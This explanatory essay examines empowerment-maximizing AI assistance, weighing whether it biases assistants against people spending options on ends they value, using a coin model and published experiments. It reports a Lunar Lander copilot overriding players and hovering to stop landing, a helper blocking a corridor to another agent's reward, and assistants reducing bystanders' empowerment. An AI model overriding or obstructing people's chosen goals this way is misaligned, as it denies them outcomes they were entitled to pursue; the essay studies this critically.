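# Instrumental and Consummatory Human Goals under Empowerment-Maximizing Assistance

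## What are empowerment, instrumental goals and consummatory goals?

Empowerment-maximizing assistance is a proposal for building AI systems that help people without first working out what they want. The assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly the number of different futures the person can bring about by their own actions. Researchers offer it as an alternative to a more common approach in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), in which the system infers a person's wishes and then tries to satisfy them.

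Suppose a 40-year-old woman with $60,000 in savings asks an assistant whether to spend the money on a year of travel or a master's degree. An assistant that tries to satisfy her wishes would look for signs of which she prefers, while one that maximizes empowerment would compare what she could do after each. Both use up the money, but the degree gives her a qualification that some employers require, while the trip mostly gives her the experience itself. By the second measure, the degree looks like the better answer, as it would for almost anyone who asked.

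If a person wants a degree for the jobs it leads to, the degree is an instrumental goal, one pursued for what it makes possible later. If she wants to take a trip for its own sake, the trip is a consummatory goal, and taking it uses money and time she could have spent on other things. An assistant that pushed people toward degrees more often than their own goals warrant would have an accumulation bias. Whether the empowerment objective produces such a bias depends on what the objective counts.

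### Why help someone without guessing their goals?

The standard formal model of helpful AI is the assistance game. A person and a machine try to maximize the same reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), but only the person knows the function, so the machine has to infer it from the person's behavior. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe two ways this inference can go wrong. The machine may have a bad model of how people act, for instance because it assumes that they choose more or less rationally, or its list of candidate goals may not include the person's real goal.

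In a small grid-world experiment, a simulated person stood in the middle with a heavy block on each side, and an assistant that could move the blocks tried to guess which square the person was heading for. When the assistant considered two candidate squares and one was correct, the person reached the goal in every trial. The person reached it in 55% of trials when neither candidate was correct, and in 50% when the assistant treated every square as a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the goal. The person then waited on the adjacent square, and because the assistant learned nothing new from this, it left the block there until time ran out.

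This is an argument against relying on goal inference only when the list of goals is long or wrong. Du and colleagues report that with a short and accurate list, it was the best strategy they tried. But people have many goals. An assistant that has "advance her career" and "buy a house" among its candidates, but nothing about Patagonia, has the same problem as the one with the missing square.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people may not know their goals, may pursue them badly, and may change their minds. An assistance game requires that a true utility function exists and that the machine could in principle identify it. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) doubt that human goals are stable or identifiable enough for that. If the woman with the savings leans toward the trip in January and the degree in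 March, more observation will not settle which goal the assistant should serve.

Another motive for empowerment is to let people act for themselves. Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but they would rather it move the objects and let the person walk. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares this to raising a child, where a good parent equips the child to make decisions instead of dictating the best outcome. The comparison is attractive, but it suits a child better than a retiree, because parents build up options for someone who has yet to find out what to do with them.

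### Measuring options in bits

Empowerment as a measure is older than the idea of using it for assistance. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, looked for a single quantity that any animal or robot could usefully increase, whatever its body and surroundings. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, lists narrower candidates: the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. They argued that having more of any of these lets the creature do more things. Their slogan for the general principle was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

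Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about the future state of the world. As a formula:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the person's action, or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state of the world n steps later. In the 2005 definition, S′ is the agent's own sensor readings at that point, so influence the agent could never perceive does not count. The term p(a) gives the probability that the person picks each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between action and outcome, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome, on average. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no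 question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the woman is in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room, and she picks one at random with equal chances. A friend needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which room she is in, so H(S′) is 2 bits. If the friend learns which door she took, no uncertainty remains, so H(S′ | A) is 0. The mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, which is also the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms.

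Now suppose that a porter behind each door sends her to one of the four rooms at random. All four rooms are still possible, but her friend can't learn anything about her room from knowing her door, so the mutual information drops to 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Variety that she doesn't control adds nothing to empowerment, and neither do duplicate outcomes. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that operates four doors, one of them too small for the person and two of them leading to the same place. Opening all four gives the person only two distinct destinations, or 1 bit.

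The "max" in the formula means that empowerment is the highest mutual information over every way the woman might choose a door, so it measures what she could do rather than what she does. If she takes the same door every morning out of habit, her action and her room are both certain in advance, so the mutual information is zero, but her empowerment is still 2 bits.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach within a set number of steps, called the horizon, which the designer has to choose. On an empty, infinite grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, Klyubin and colleagues give empowerment over n steps as the logarithm of 2n² + 2n + 1, the number of squares the agent can reach. It can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, and 61 squares corresponds to about 5.93 bits.

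The designer also has to decide what counts as a different state. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, five-step empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of the agent's and the box's final positions now counted separately. When they removed the box's position from what the agent could sense, the increase vanished. The calculation doesn't include whether anyone wants the box in a particular place. Leaving out preferences makes the measure general enough to apply to anything with sensors and limbs, but it is also the main concern when the agent is a person with plans.

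In the 2005 papers, Klyubin and colleagues recommend seeking money, status and control only as a rule of thumb for someone who "doesn't know what to do," all else being equal. An assistant that maximizes empowerment applies this rule even to people who may already know what they want to do.

### Two later measures

The maximum is hard to compute because an assistant observes only how people actually behave. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore replaces it with effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information computed for the person's actual behavior. If the woman in the hallway alternates between only two of the doors, her effective empowerment is 1 bit, although her empowerment is 2 bits.

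This version has no fixed horizon. It measures how the current action relates to the state at a randomly drawn future moment. A discount factor (the weight on the next period relative to the present one) sets how far ahead that moment tends to be. On average, it is about ten steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 and about a hundred with 0.99. The objective adds up this measure over time, so the assistant also has reason to help the person reach positions where their actions will matter later.

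The paper presents this as an advantage for the person too, since the assistant supports the states that people try to reach rather than every state they could reach. That seems right, but the definition also has the odd consequence that someone who always does the same thing in the same situation has an effective empowerment of zero, however much they like doing it.

Heitzig and Potham object that a purely information-theoretic measure has no clear link to achieving anything. Their alternative, goal-attainment power, adds up how reliably and how soon a person could attain each of many possible goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare the two measures and describe goals as "completely absent" from the older, information-theoretic one.

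### Where "instrumental" and "consummatory" come from

The idea that some things are worth wanting only for what they lead to goes back at least to the fourth century BC. Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that every art and pursuit aims at some good, and that some of these ends are activities while others are products of activities. The end of shipbuilding is a ship, and the end of medicine is health. Lesser goals serve greater ones, and Aristotle asks whether there is one goal that people pursue for its own sake and for which they pursue everything else.

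Aristotle begins by calling wealth the proper end of economics, just as victory is the end of strategy. A few chapters later he dismisses the money-maker's life because wealth is "only useful," a means to something else. These claims are consistent because something can be the end of one activity and still be a means within a person's life. But they show how easily an expert in producing some means could mistake it for an end in itself.

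The term "consummatory" came much later, through research on pigeons. In 1918 the animal psychologist Wallace Craig published a paper on appetites and aversions in instinctive behavior. Richard W. Burkhardt, in the encyclopedia entry *Craig, Wallace*, explains that Craig distinguished the searching behavior that starts an instinctive cycle from the "consummatory action" that ends it. Craig defined an appetite as "a state of agitation" that lasts as long as a particular stimulus is missing. When the animal finds the stimulus, it performs the concluding act and comes to relative rest. Craig may not have originated this distinction. *Medial Preoptic Regulation of the Ventral Tegmental Area* credits him with the terms but credits the idea to an earlier writer, apparently the physiologist Charles Sherrington.

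Biologists still distinguish appetitive from consummatory behaviour. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* puts foraging, hunting and approaching food in the appetitive phase, and uses "consummatory" only for the actions that fulfil the goal and satisfy the need. The boundary between the phases is often hard to draw, but they seem to rely on different mechanisms. *Trait Anticipatory Pleasure Predicts Effort Expenditure for Reward*, which applies these terms to human pleasure, reports that rodents without dopamine make less effort to approach food but react normally to a sweet taste. Mice with extra dopamine pursue food more vigorously but show no more liking for it. Most of this evidence comes from animals, but it gives reason to doubt that more pursuit means more enjoyment.

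The American philosopher John Dewey used "instrumental" and "consummatory" together in a discussion of mind in his Gifford Lectures, published in 1929 as *The Quest for Certainty*. Dewey argues that when surroundings become precarious, behavior becomes more hesitant and preparatory, and acts become "relatively more instrumental and less consummatory or final." Even the consummatory acts are then "haunted by a sense of what may issue from them." The difference is one of degree and varies with how uncertain things are. Dewey was not writing about machines, but his account suggests that an assistant that treats a person's goals as permanently unknown would constantly prepare, because its uncertainty never ends.

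Craig's cycle has an end point, as when a fed pigeon stops looking for food. The empowerment formula has no such end point, so a person who already has many options would always score higher with more.

### Means and ends, saving and spending

The word "consummatory" comes from "consummate" (to complete), but it is easily confused with "consume" (to use up). People complete many of their goals by spending something on them, but completing and using up are separate ideas. Whether a person pursues something as a means or as an end is therefore a different question from whether the pursuit adds to the person's later options or uses them up, and all four combinations occur.

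| | Adds to later options | Uses up later options |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted as a means** | A bookkeeping course taken to get a job | Quitting a job to train full time for one race |
| **Wanted as an end** | Learning Portuguese for the love of it | A year of travel paid for out of savings |

Instrumental goals in the top left and consummatory goals in the bottom right are the typical cases, which is why people treat the distinctions as one. Cases in the other two corners are less common but still ordinary, and many goods are both means and ends.

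An empowerment score can depend on whether an action adds to a person's options or uses them up, but not on why the person acts. The formula includes only actions, later states and the probabilities that connect them. For example, two women with the same savings might enroll in the same degree, one because she wants a promotion and the other because she has long wanted to read medieval history. If the degree gives both the same options, their empowerment is identical.

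The later measures do not change this much. A person's reasons can influence effective empowerment indirectly, by shaping their behavior, but two people who behave alike for different reasons still get the same number. Goal-attainment power includes candidate goals, but Heitzig and Potham require the total to depend only on how attainable those goals are, not on which goals they are. Their assistant forms no belief about which goal the person holds. The goal "be on a ferry in the Chilean fjords" is counted in the sum the same way as "hold a certificate in project management."

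So an assistant with any of these objectives cannot be biased against goals merely because they are ends. It would encourage the Portuguese lessons, and it would tend to discourage quitting a job for the race, even though quitting is only a means. If it discourages the year of travel, the reason is the year's effect on the number of reachable states. That effect depends on the horizon and on whether the designer's list of states includes anything the traveler brings home.

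## Do the formal measures count spending as a loss?

A small model shows how spending affects an empowerment score. The woman's savings become seven coins, and her year of travel becomes concerts. In each period she either spends one coin on a concert or stays at home, and the state of the world is the number of coins she has left. The calculations with these coins are illustrations, not published results.

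With seven coins and a horizon of seven periods, she can finish with any number of coins from zero to seven, which makes eight end states. Because nothing in this world happens by chance, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of 8, or 3 bits. Suppose she goes to four concerts, and the assistant then recalculates her empowerment over a new seven-period horizon. She has three coins left, so she can finish with zero, one, two or three, and these four end states give 2 bits. Going to the concerts lowered her empowerment by one bit, and no other part of the formula rose to offset the loss.

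She could instead spend three coins on a course that later pays eleven, which would leave her with 7 − 3 + 11 = 15 coins. Once the horizon is long enough for her to spend them all, she has 16 possible end states, or 4 bits. The course therefore adds one bit to her score, while the concerts subtract one. An assistant that compares the two scores will favor the course, whether or not she likes music.

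Someone with c coins and a horizon of n periods can reach min(c, n) + 1 end states, because she can spend at most one coin per period and no more than she has. A concert therefore lowers her score whenever she has n coins or fewer.

Because empowerment is logarithmic, each concert reduces it by more as her coins run out. Going from seven coins to six reduces it by about 0.19 bits, while spending the last coin reduces it by a full bit. This is partly sensible, since most people would agree that a reserve matters more when it is small. But if she had planned to spend her seven coins on seven concerts, the largest penalty falls on the concert that completes the plan.

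Published versions of the measure behave similarly. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment," which counts only the action sequences that a starting budget allows. Du and colleagues also use a faster substitute for empowerment, the variance of final states across many randomly simulated futures. If the woman is equally likely to choose to go out or stay in each period, the variance of her final purse is 1.75 with seven coins and about 0.36 with three. The four concerts cut her empowerment by a third and the substitute by almost four fifths.

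### Money beyond the horizon

All of this depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. With a horizon of three periods, she has four possible end states whether she starts with seven coins (seven, six, five or four left) or three coins (three, two, one or zero left). Going to four concerts would therefore not count as a loss, because she could not have used those four extra coins within the horizon.

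| Empowerment in bits | 3 periods ahead | 7 periods ahead | 15 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 coins** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **7 coins** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **15 coins** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A designer who worried about accumulation might therefore shorten the horizon. This reduces the measured loss from spending, but it also removes the reason to invest. With a horizon of seven periods, the fifteen coins from the course score no higher than the seven she started with. If the eleven coins arrive after the horizon ends, the assistant counts only the fee. She has four coins left, which give her five end states and 2.32 bits, so the course counts as a loss, just as the concerts do. The setting that stops the assistant from discouraging her from buying concert tickets would also lead it to advise against the course.

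Experiments in simulated worlds also show how much the horizon (the number of steps ahead that the measure covers) matters. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) notes that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a locked room with walls a step away scores the same as one in an open field. In the paper's 100-square maze, a five-step horizon gives scores from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, and the highest-scoring squares are those from which the agent can quickly reach many others. With a hundred-step horizon, the agent can reach every square from every other, so all squares score the same and the measure gives no guidance.

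Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, found a similar effect with the discount factor, which sets the horizon in their version. They computed empowerment for a room divided by a wall with one door. With a discount factor of 0.5, which gives a horizon of only a step or two, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each half of the room. With 0.95, or about twenty steps, the high scores were concentrated around the door.

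Lengthening the horizon removes only the differences that an agent can undo. In the maze, a long horizon makes all squares equal because the agent can always walk back. The woman can't get a coin back after spending it, so seven coins are worth 3 bits and three coins 2 bits even with a horizon of a thousand periods.

### Putting the concerts in the state

An obvious objection is that the model leaves out the point of going to a concert. The woman comes home with at least a memory, and a fair list of states would include it.

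Suppose there are two kinds of concert, jazz and chamber music, and the state records how many of each she has heard as well as how many coins she has left. With seven coins and seven periods, she can hear any combination of up to seven further concerts. There are 36 such combinations, or 5.17 bits. After she has heard four concerts, her remaining three coins allow 10 further combinations, or 3.32 bits.

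Recording the concerts increases her loss over the same four evenings from 1 bit to 1.85, because each unspent coin now stands for a choice between two experiences. Keeping money preserves more bits when it can buy more interesting things.

She also earns nothing for the concerts she has heard. Suppose she went to two of each kind. All 10 end states she can still reach include those four concerts, so the concerts do not distinguish one end state from another. Empowerment measures how much the future varies with her actions. In its theoretical part, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* conditions the mutual information in effective empowerment on the full history of states and the person's past actions, so the calculation treats the past as fixed. A past concert can raise the score only by changing what she can do next, for example if she met a violin teacher during the interval.

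The reply also fails if we count whole paths instead of end states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths through the horizon when the world has no chance in it. With one kind of concert, seven coins allow 128 different sequences of evenings out and evenings in, or 7 bits. Three coins allow 64, or 6 bits. Spending four coins on concerts still lowers empowerment by exactly one bit, because the measure counts only paths that start from today.

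Salge and colleagues consider an even fuller memory. If an agent could sense every action it had ever taken, every sequence of actions would lead to a different state, and it would have the same empowerment in every situation. In the coin model, such a memory would include the evenings when the woman walked to the box office with an empty purse and walked home again. She would have 7 bits of empowerment whether she had seven coins or none. This would remove the bias against spending, but the assistant would also have no reason to prefer that she have any money. Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods," after beings so powerful and well informed that no situation looks better to them than another.

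If a designer added a separate reward for each concert she hears, someone would have to decide what a concert is worth compared with a coin. Empowerment was appealing because nobody would have to make that judgment.

### Holding an option and using it

Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not, and they expect most people to say yes, even people with no bottle to open at the moment. If someone has only one bottle of wine, still full, a corkscrew lets them end the evening with the bottle either full or empty, which is 1 bit of empowerment. Without a corkscrew, the bottle can only stay full, which is 0 bits. After they drink the wine, the bottle can only be empty, so using the corkscrew reduces their empowerment from 1 bit to 0.

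The "max" in the definition means that a state is scored by the most influential way of acting from there. Du and colleagues note that this hypothetical behavior is used only to compute the score and never determines what anyone does. An option therefore counts in full even if a person never uses it, and using it adds to the score only through any new options it leads to.

Ji and colleagues distinguish "being in control" from "actively exerting control." A hiker on a mountaintop who could take any of several trails is in control, and one who walks down a trail is exerting control. They computed policies for both on a simulated hill that was easier to descend than to climb. The agent that maximized the original kind of empowerment, which they call potential empowerment, climbed to the top and stayed there. The agent that maximized effective empowerment learned to take different routes down.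 In a second simulated world, a key at the top of a hallway gave access to closed areas. The agent maximizing potential empowerment fetched the key, carried it to the middle of the room and stopped at the point from which it could reach the most places.

Staying on the mountaintop is the best policy here because the agent collects the score again at every step. Du and colleagues' assistant also tries to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, and its reward at each step includes the person's current empowerment, multiplied by a weight. Heitzig and Potham also add up power over future periods, but measure it differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score only the current state, but point out that a deployed assistant would add up scores over all the states it visits, and that this can change which policy looks best.

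Because spending lowers the score of the woman with the coins, adding up her scores over time favors plans in which she waits to spend. The table compares three plans over seven periods. She is scored at the start of each period, with the horizon reset to seven periods each time.

| Plan | Coins at the start of each period | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Four concerts, then stay home** | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 16.7 bits |
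| **Stay home, then four concerts** | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 19.7 bits |
| **No concerts** | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 21.0 bits |

The first two plans contain the same four concerts and leave her with the same three coins, but the second gets 3 bits more because she holds the coins for longer. Discounting can't change the ranking. Whatever positive weights the designer puts on the seven periods, never going comes first and going early comes last, because in every period she has at least as many coins if she waits as if she doesn't. Discounting usually makes a planner impatient, but here it applies to the options she holds, and the concerts don't appear in the sum.

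Designers have a practical reason to add up scores over time. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares its usual assistant, which has a discount factor of 0.9, with a greedy one that always takes the action with the best immediate score. The greedy assistant did far worse in a grid world like the one with the heavy blocks. Clearing a path can take several moves, and an assistant that ignores later scores has little reason to make the early ones. Counting later scores helps when there are blocks to clear, but it works against a person who has already reached a good moment to spend.

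### Untouched savings and Friday habits

The results so far concern potential empowerment. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), recent work on assistance uses approximations of effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. The value of savings differs greatly between the two measures.

Someone who always does the same thing has an effective empowerment of zero, so if the woman never goes out, she scores zero however many coins she has. An assistant with this objective has no reason to help her save money she will never spend. This result matches common sense, unlike the one potential empowerment gives.

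Now suppose she goes to a concert half the time, unpredictably. Over one period, her choice determines whether she ends up with one coin fewer, so her effective empowerment is 1 bit. It is the same whether she has seven coins or three, and it falls to zero only when she has none. Measured one period ahead, spending therefore counts as a loss only when she spends her last coin.

The assistant again favors thrift if it adds up the scores. At this rate, her seven coins last 14 periods on average, for a total of 14 bits, against 6 bits for someone who starts with three coins. If she goes only a quarter of the time, each period is worth less, about 0.81 bits, but the coins last 28 periods and the total rises to about 23 bits. Discounting does help in this case, since a discount factor of 0.9 brings both rates of spending to about 7.5 bits. The total doesn't favor hoarding, since a woman who never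 spends still scores zero and the highest totals go to someone who spends occasionally and unpredictably.

That last condition is a strange one to require of a person, because the woman also scores zero if she loves her Friday concert and never misses it, just as she would if she never went. The assistant then has no more reason to protect the seven concerts she hears than to protect the untouched savings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if an observer knows a person's goal, and the person pursues it without randomness, the person's actions generate no further information about what happens. They conclude that maximizing this kind of information and pursuing a goal are "opposite activities," since the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

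The result depends on the assistant knowing the goal. If the woman picks a different kind of concert every week, and the assistant can't predict which she will want, her choices carry information even if she always gets what she wants. People whose tastes change will therefore score higher than people who found what they like years ago. Nothing about enjoyment justifies that difference, and older people may well enjoy their choices more, because they have had longer to find out what they like.

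*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the text that a language model can easily predict and to leave less predictable decisions to the person, on the theory that predictable text involves little empowerment. This seems right for boilerplate code, because hardly anyone writes it for pleasure. The same rule would work poorly for a man who bakes the same loaf every Sunday because he enjoys it. His next step is easy to predict, but he would not want an assistant to take it over.

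Some pleasures also leave the state unchanged. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimated the effective empowerment of individual moves by AI agents in two text-based puzzles. Moves that led to a new position scored much higher than moves that the rules blocked, such as walking into a box. This is a good way to find the important moves in a puzzle. But if the woman spends an evening listening to a record she already owns, she ends it with the same coins and the same record. The evening therefore scores like a blocked move, unless the designer's list of states includes something about how it went.

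### When a concert costs nothing

A lower score after spending amounts to an accumulation bias only if the assistant can influence what the woman does and its advice departs from her own goals. If she is saving for a violin, advice to keep her coins will fit her goals for months, until the day she goes to buy the violin.

Potential empowerment falls when she spends coins that she could have used within the horizon and can't replace in time. If she can earn money, she can replace some of what she spends. Suppose she can use any period to work for one coin instead of going out or resting. Starting from seven coins, she can finish seven periods with anything from 0 to 14 coins, which is 15 end states and 3.91 bits. Starting from three coins, she has 11 end states and 3.46 bits. Four concerts now lower her potential empowerment by less than half a bit, and with a horizon of 100 periods they lower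 it by about 0.05 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* makes a stronger assumption in its proof that links empowerment to reward, which is that the person can reach any state given unlimited time. This assumption fits a person who can earn money much better than one who can't.

Some lost options, unlike spent money, can't be earned back. The same paper includes the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. A longer horizon would not help, because it would only count more of the vacations.

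The other way to remove the penalty is to end the horizon when the person's time ends. Suppose the woman has seven coins and seven periods left, and the assistant looks ahead only as far as the last period. Her scores add up to 15.3 bits whether she goes to a concert every period or stays home every period. She would have no time left to spend the coins she saved by staying home, so they add nothing to her total, and the assistant has no reason to object to any of the concerts.

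With three coins and seven periods left, the assistant again favors waiting. Going to concerts in the first three periods gives a total of 4.6 bits, while saving them for the last three gives 12.6. An assistant with a realistic horizon would let her spend everything before the end, but would still prefer that she do so as late as possible.

The largest penalty from a fixed horizon therefore falls on people who have stopped earning. A 30-year-old with a salary can replace the price of a concert within weeks, so a far-sighted assistant would count almost no loss. For a 75-year-old with the same savings and no wages, the same four evenings would count as a loss of the full bit, unless the designer had shortened the horizon with age.

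## How have assistants trained on empowerment behaved?

The coin model implies that an empowerment-maximizing assistant will discourage, or at least delay, steps that achieve a goal by giving up options. Researchers have built few such assistants, and most of those helped simulated people in small games. But in a 2020 study with real people, one assistant failed in the way the model suggests.

### Landing a spacecraft

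In the first tests, Du and colleagues used the grid world with the heavy blocks. Their assistant increased the person's empowerment without guessing the goal. With blocks on all four sides, the simulated person reached the goal in every trial, taking 4.8 steps on average. When the assistant instead chose between two candidate goals, one of which was correct, the person took 2.6 steps on average.

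Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft with three thrusters and tries to land it between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls and could replace the player's input when it rated another action much higher. The copilot wasn't given the flags' location, so it could infer the landing site only from the player's last 20 inputs.

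Each person played with two copilots. Training rewarded both for successful landings and gave one an additional empowerment bonus, weighted by 0.001. The bonus was the faster substitute for empowerment, here the variance of the lander's final position across ten simulated futures. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with each copilot without knowing how the two differed.

Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and in 33% with the one with the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control of the lander higher with it (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the copilot steadied the lander but somewhat reduced their control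 of the side thrusters.

This is good evidence for adding a small empowerment reward to an assistant that is already rewarded for landing. It is weaker evidence about an assistant trained on empowerment alone, because both copilots were also trained on the landing reward.

When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Landing lowers the empowerment score because a lander on the ground stays where it is, while one in the air can still come down in many places. The copilot therefore kept the player's options open by preventing the player from landing, which was the goal of the game.

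### Bad tuning or a bad target?

One defense of empowerment is that the hovering was a tuning problem, since most machine-learning systems fail at some settings and this one worked well at the right setting. Another part of the defense is that the game is too short to show how an assistant maximizing empowerment would act in the long run. Suppose fuel is limited, running out means a fatal crash, and the pilot will live on the surface for years after a safe landing. Hovering then protects the pilot's options for only a few minutes, and an assistant that planned years ahead would land.

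Critics answer that empowerment was supposed to be safe to maximize. If it were, pursuing it harder should not stop people from doing what they set out to do.

The critics have the stronger case, though the defense is right that a short game can't settle how a far-sighted assistant would behave. Part of the reason is how Du and colleagues found the right weight. They tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and counted successful landings, which they could do because they knew the players wanted to land. The designer of an assistant for people whose goals are unknown has no successes to count, and so no obvious way to tell a good weight from a bad one.

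The story about fuel also turns landing into an instrumental goal, because a pilot who will spend years on the surface needs to land in order to do other things. For a tourist who wants only to touch down, looking further ahead adds no new options on the ground, and the assistant would have reason to put off the landing for as long as the fuel lasted. A longer horizon therefore helps with instrumental goals, which were not the difficult ones to begin with.

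### A blocked corridor

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) shows that the effect of the horizon can be unpredictable. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained a helper to increase another agent's choices, measured by the states that agent could reach. The other agent was also trained software, so no people took part.

In one layout, the reward was in a dead-end corridor. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the corridor, and the other agent couldn't get to the reward. The helper treated the corridor only as a place with few choices, because an agent in a dead end can reach few squares within a few steps. The high discount factor gave a lot of weight to the time the other agent would spend there.

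When the helper had a long horizon and the same high discount factor, it left the corridor open. This makes sense, because an agent with enough time can walk in, collect the reward and walk out. On its own, this result would support the idea that hovering comes from not looking far enough ahead.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method from Du and colleagues in the same layout. With this method, the helper left the corridor open at horizons of one or two steps and blocked it at longer ones. Lengthening the horizon therefore caused the same problem it had fixed for the other measure of choice. A designer would have to test each measure in each kind of situation, and a person's life contains many more kinds than a grid world.

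The corridor is also an easy case because the other agent, unlike someone who has spent their savings, can go back.

### Sharing a kitchen

By 2024, researchers could train these assistants in more complicated games. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* first added more blocks to the grid world. With two blocks, its assistant, which maximized effective empowerment, eventually did about as well as the older method from Du and colleagues. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

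The paper then tested assistance in Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the place of the human cook, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Method from Du and colleagues | Random moves |
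|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| **Cramped Room** | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment had the highest score in every kitchen, beating random moves by about 21% to 40%. That is a fairer measure of its advantage than its lead over the other trained assistants, which were weak. Inferring the reward beat random moves in only one kitchen, by about one point, and the older empowerment method scored lower than random moves in all three.

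In one example of how the assistant earned its score in the ring-shaped kitchen, it waited for the human cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. According to the paper, following the cook's lead increases the impact of the cook's actions. Adding to the new pot was helpful if the cook had a reason to start it, but a cook who wanted soup as soon as possible might have preferred help with the nearly full one.

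Overcooked is a poor test for accumulation bias, though, because finishing a dish restores the options that making it used up. Once the cooks serve a soup, the pot is free for the next one, so an empowerment-maximizing assistant has no reason to discourage serving. Many human goals lack this property. A year of travel, for example, spends savings without replacing them.

The paper describes conflict with goals that limit a person's capacity to pursue other goals as "perhaps the main risk" of maximizing empowerment. Its example is a family that has a child and loses vacation options. The experiments don't include goals of this kind, and the paper offers no change to the objective that would stop an assistant from obstructing such a family. Its theorem linking empowerment to reward also doesn't cover choices that people can't undo.

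### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a small test in which a robot in a grid world learned to increase a person's power to reach goals, with every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and then moved out of the doorway, where it would have blocked the person. However, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, assistants trained on one user's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of grid worlds, depending on which actions the assistants could take.

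The most practical test so far is the coding assistant from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that starts well but goes wrong because of an assumption the programmer never made, and the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. The paper's assistant is trained to stop at the less predictable decisions and leave them to the programmer.

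The training method cuts a finished program at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of the text after the cut. The method multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold. The assistant then learns to write exactly that stretch and stop.

For example, suppose the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.20. The product of the first three is 0.81, and the product of all four is 0.16. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer, because the program could have continued in several ways at that point.

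In simulations, a language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. With one small model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems after empowerment training, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. Short suggestions alone don't explain the difference. The simulated programmer accepted almost the same share of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, but that pair solved only 6.4% of the problems.

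The human study was double-blind and had 18 participants. Each person worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained on empowerment, with a looser threshold of one in sixteen. The other was the same underlying model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empowerment training | Untrained, 20-token limit |
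|---|---|---|
| **Share of participants who would most enjoy using it** | 78% | 22% |
| **Average number of suggestions per person** | 208 | 333 |
| **Average length of a suggestion, in characters** | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| **Share of suggestions accepted** | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| **Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion** | 9.56 | 12.91 |

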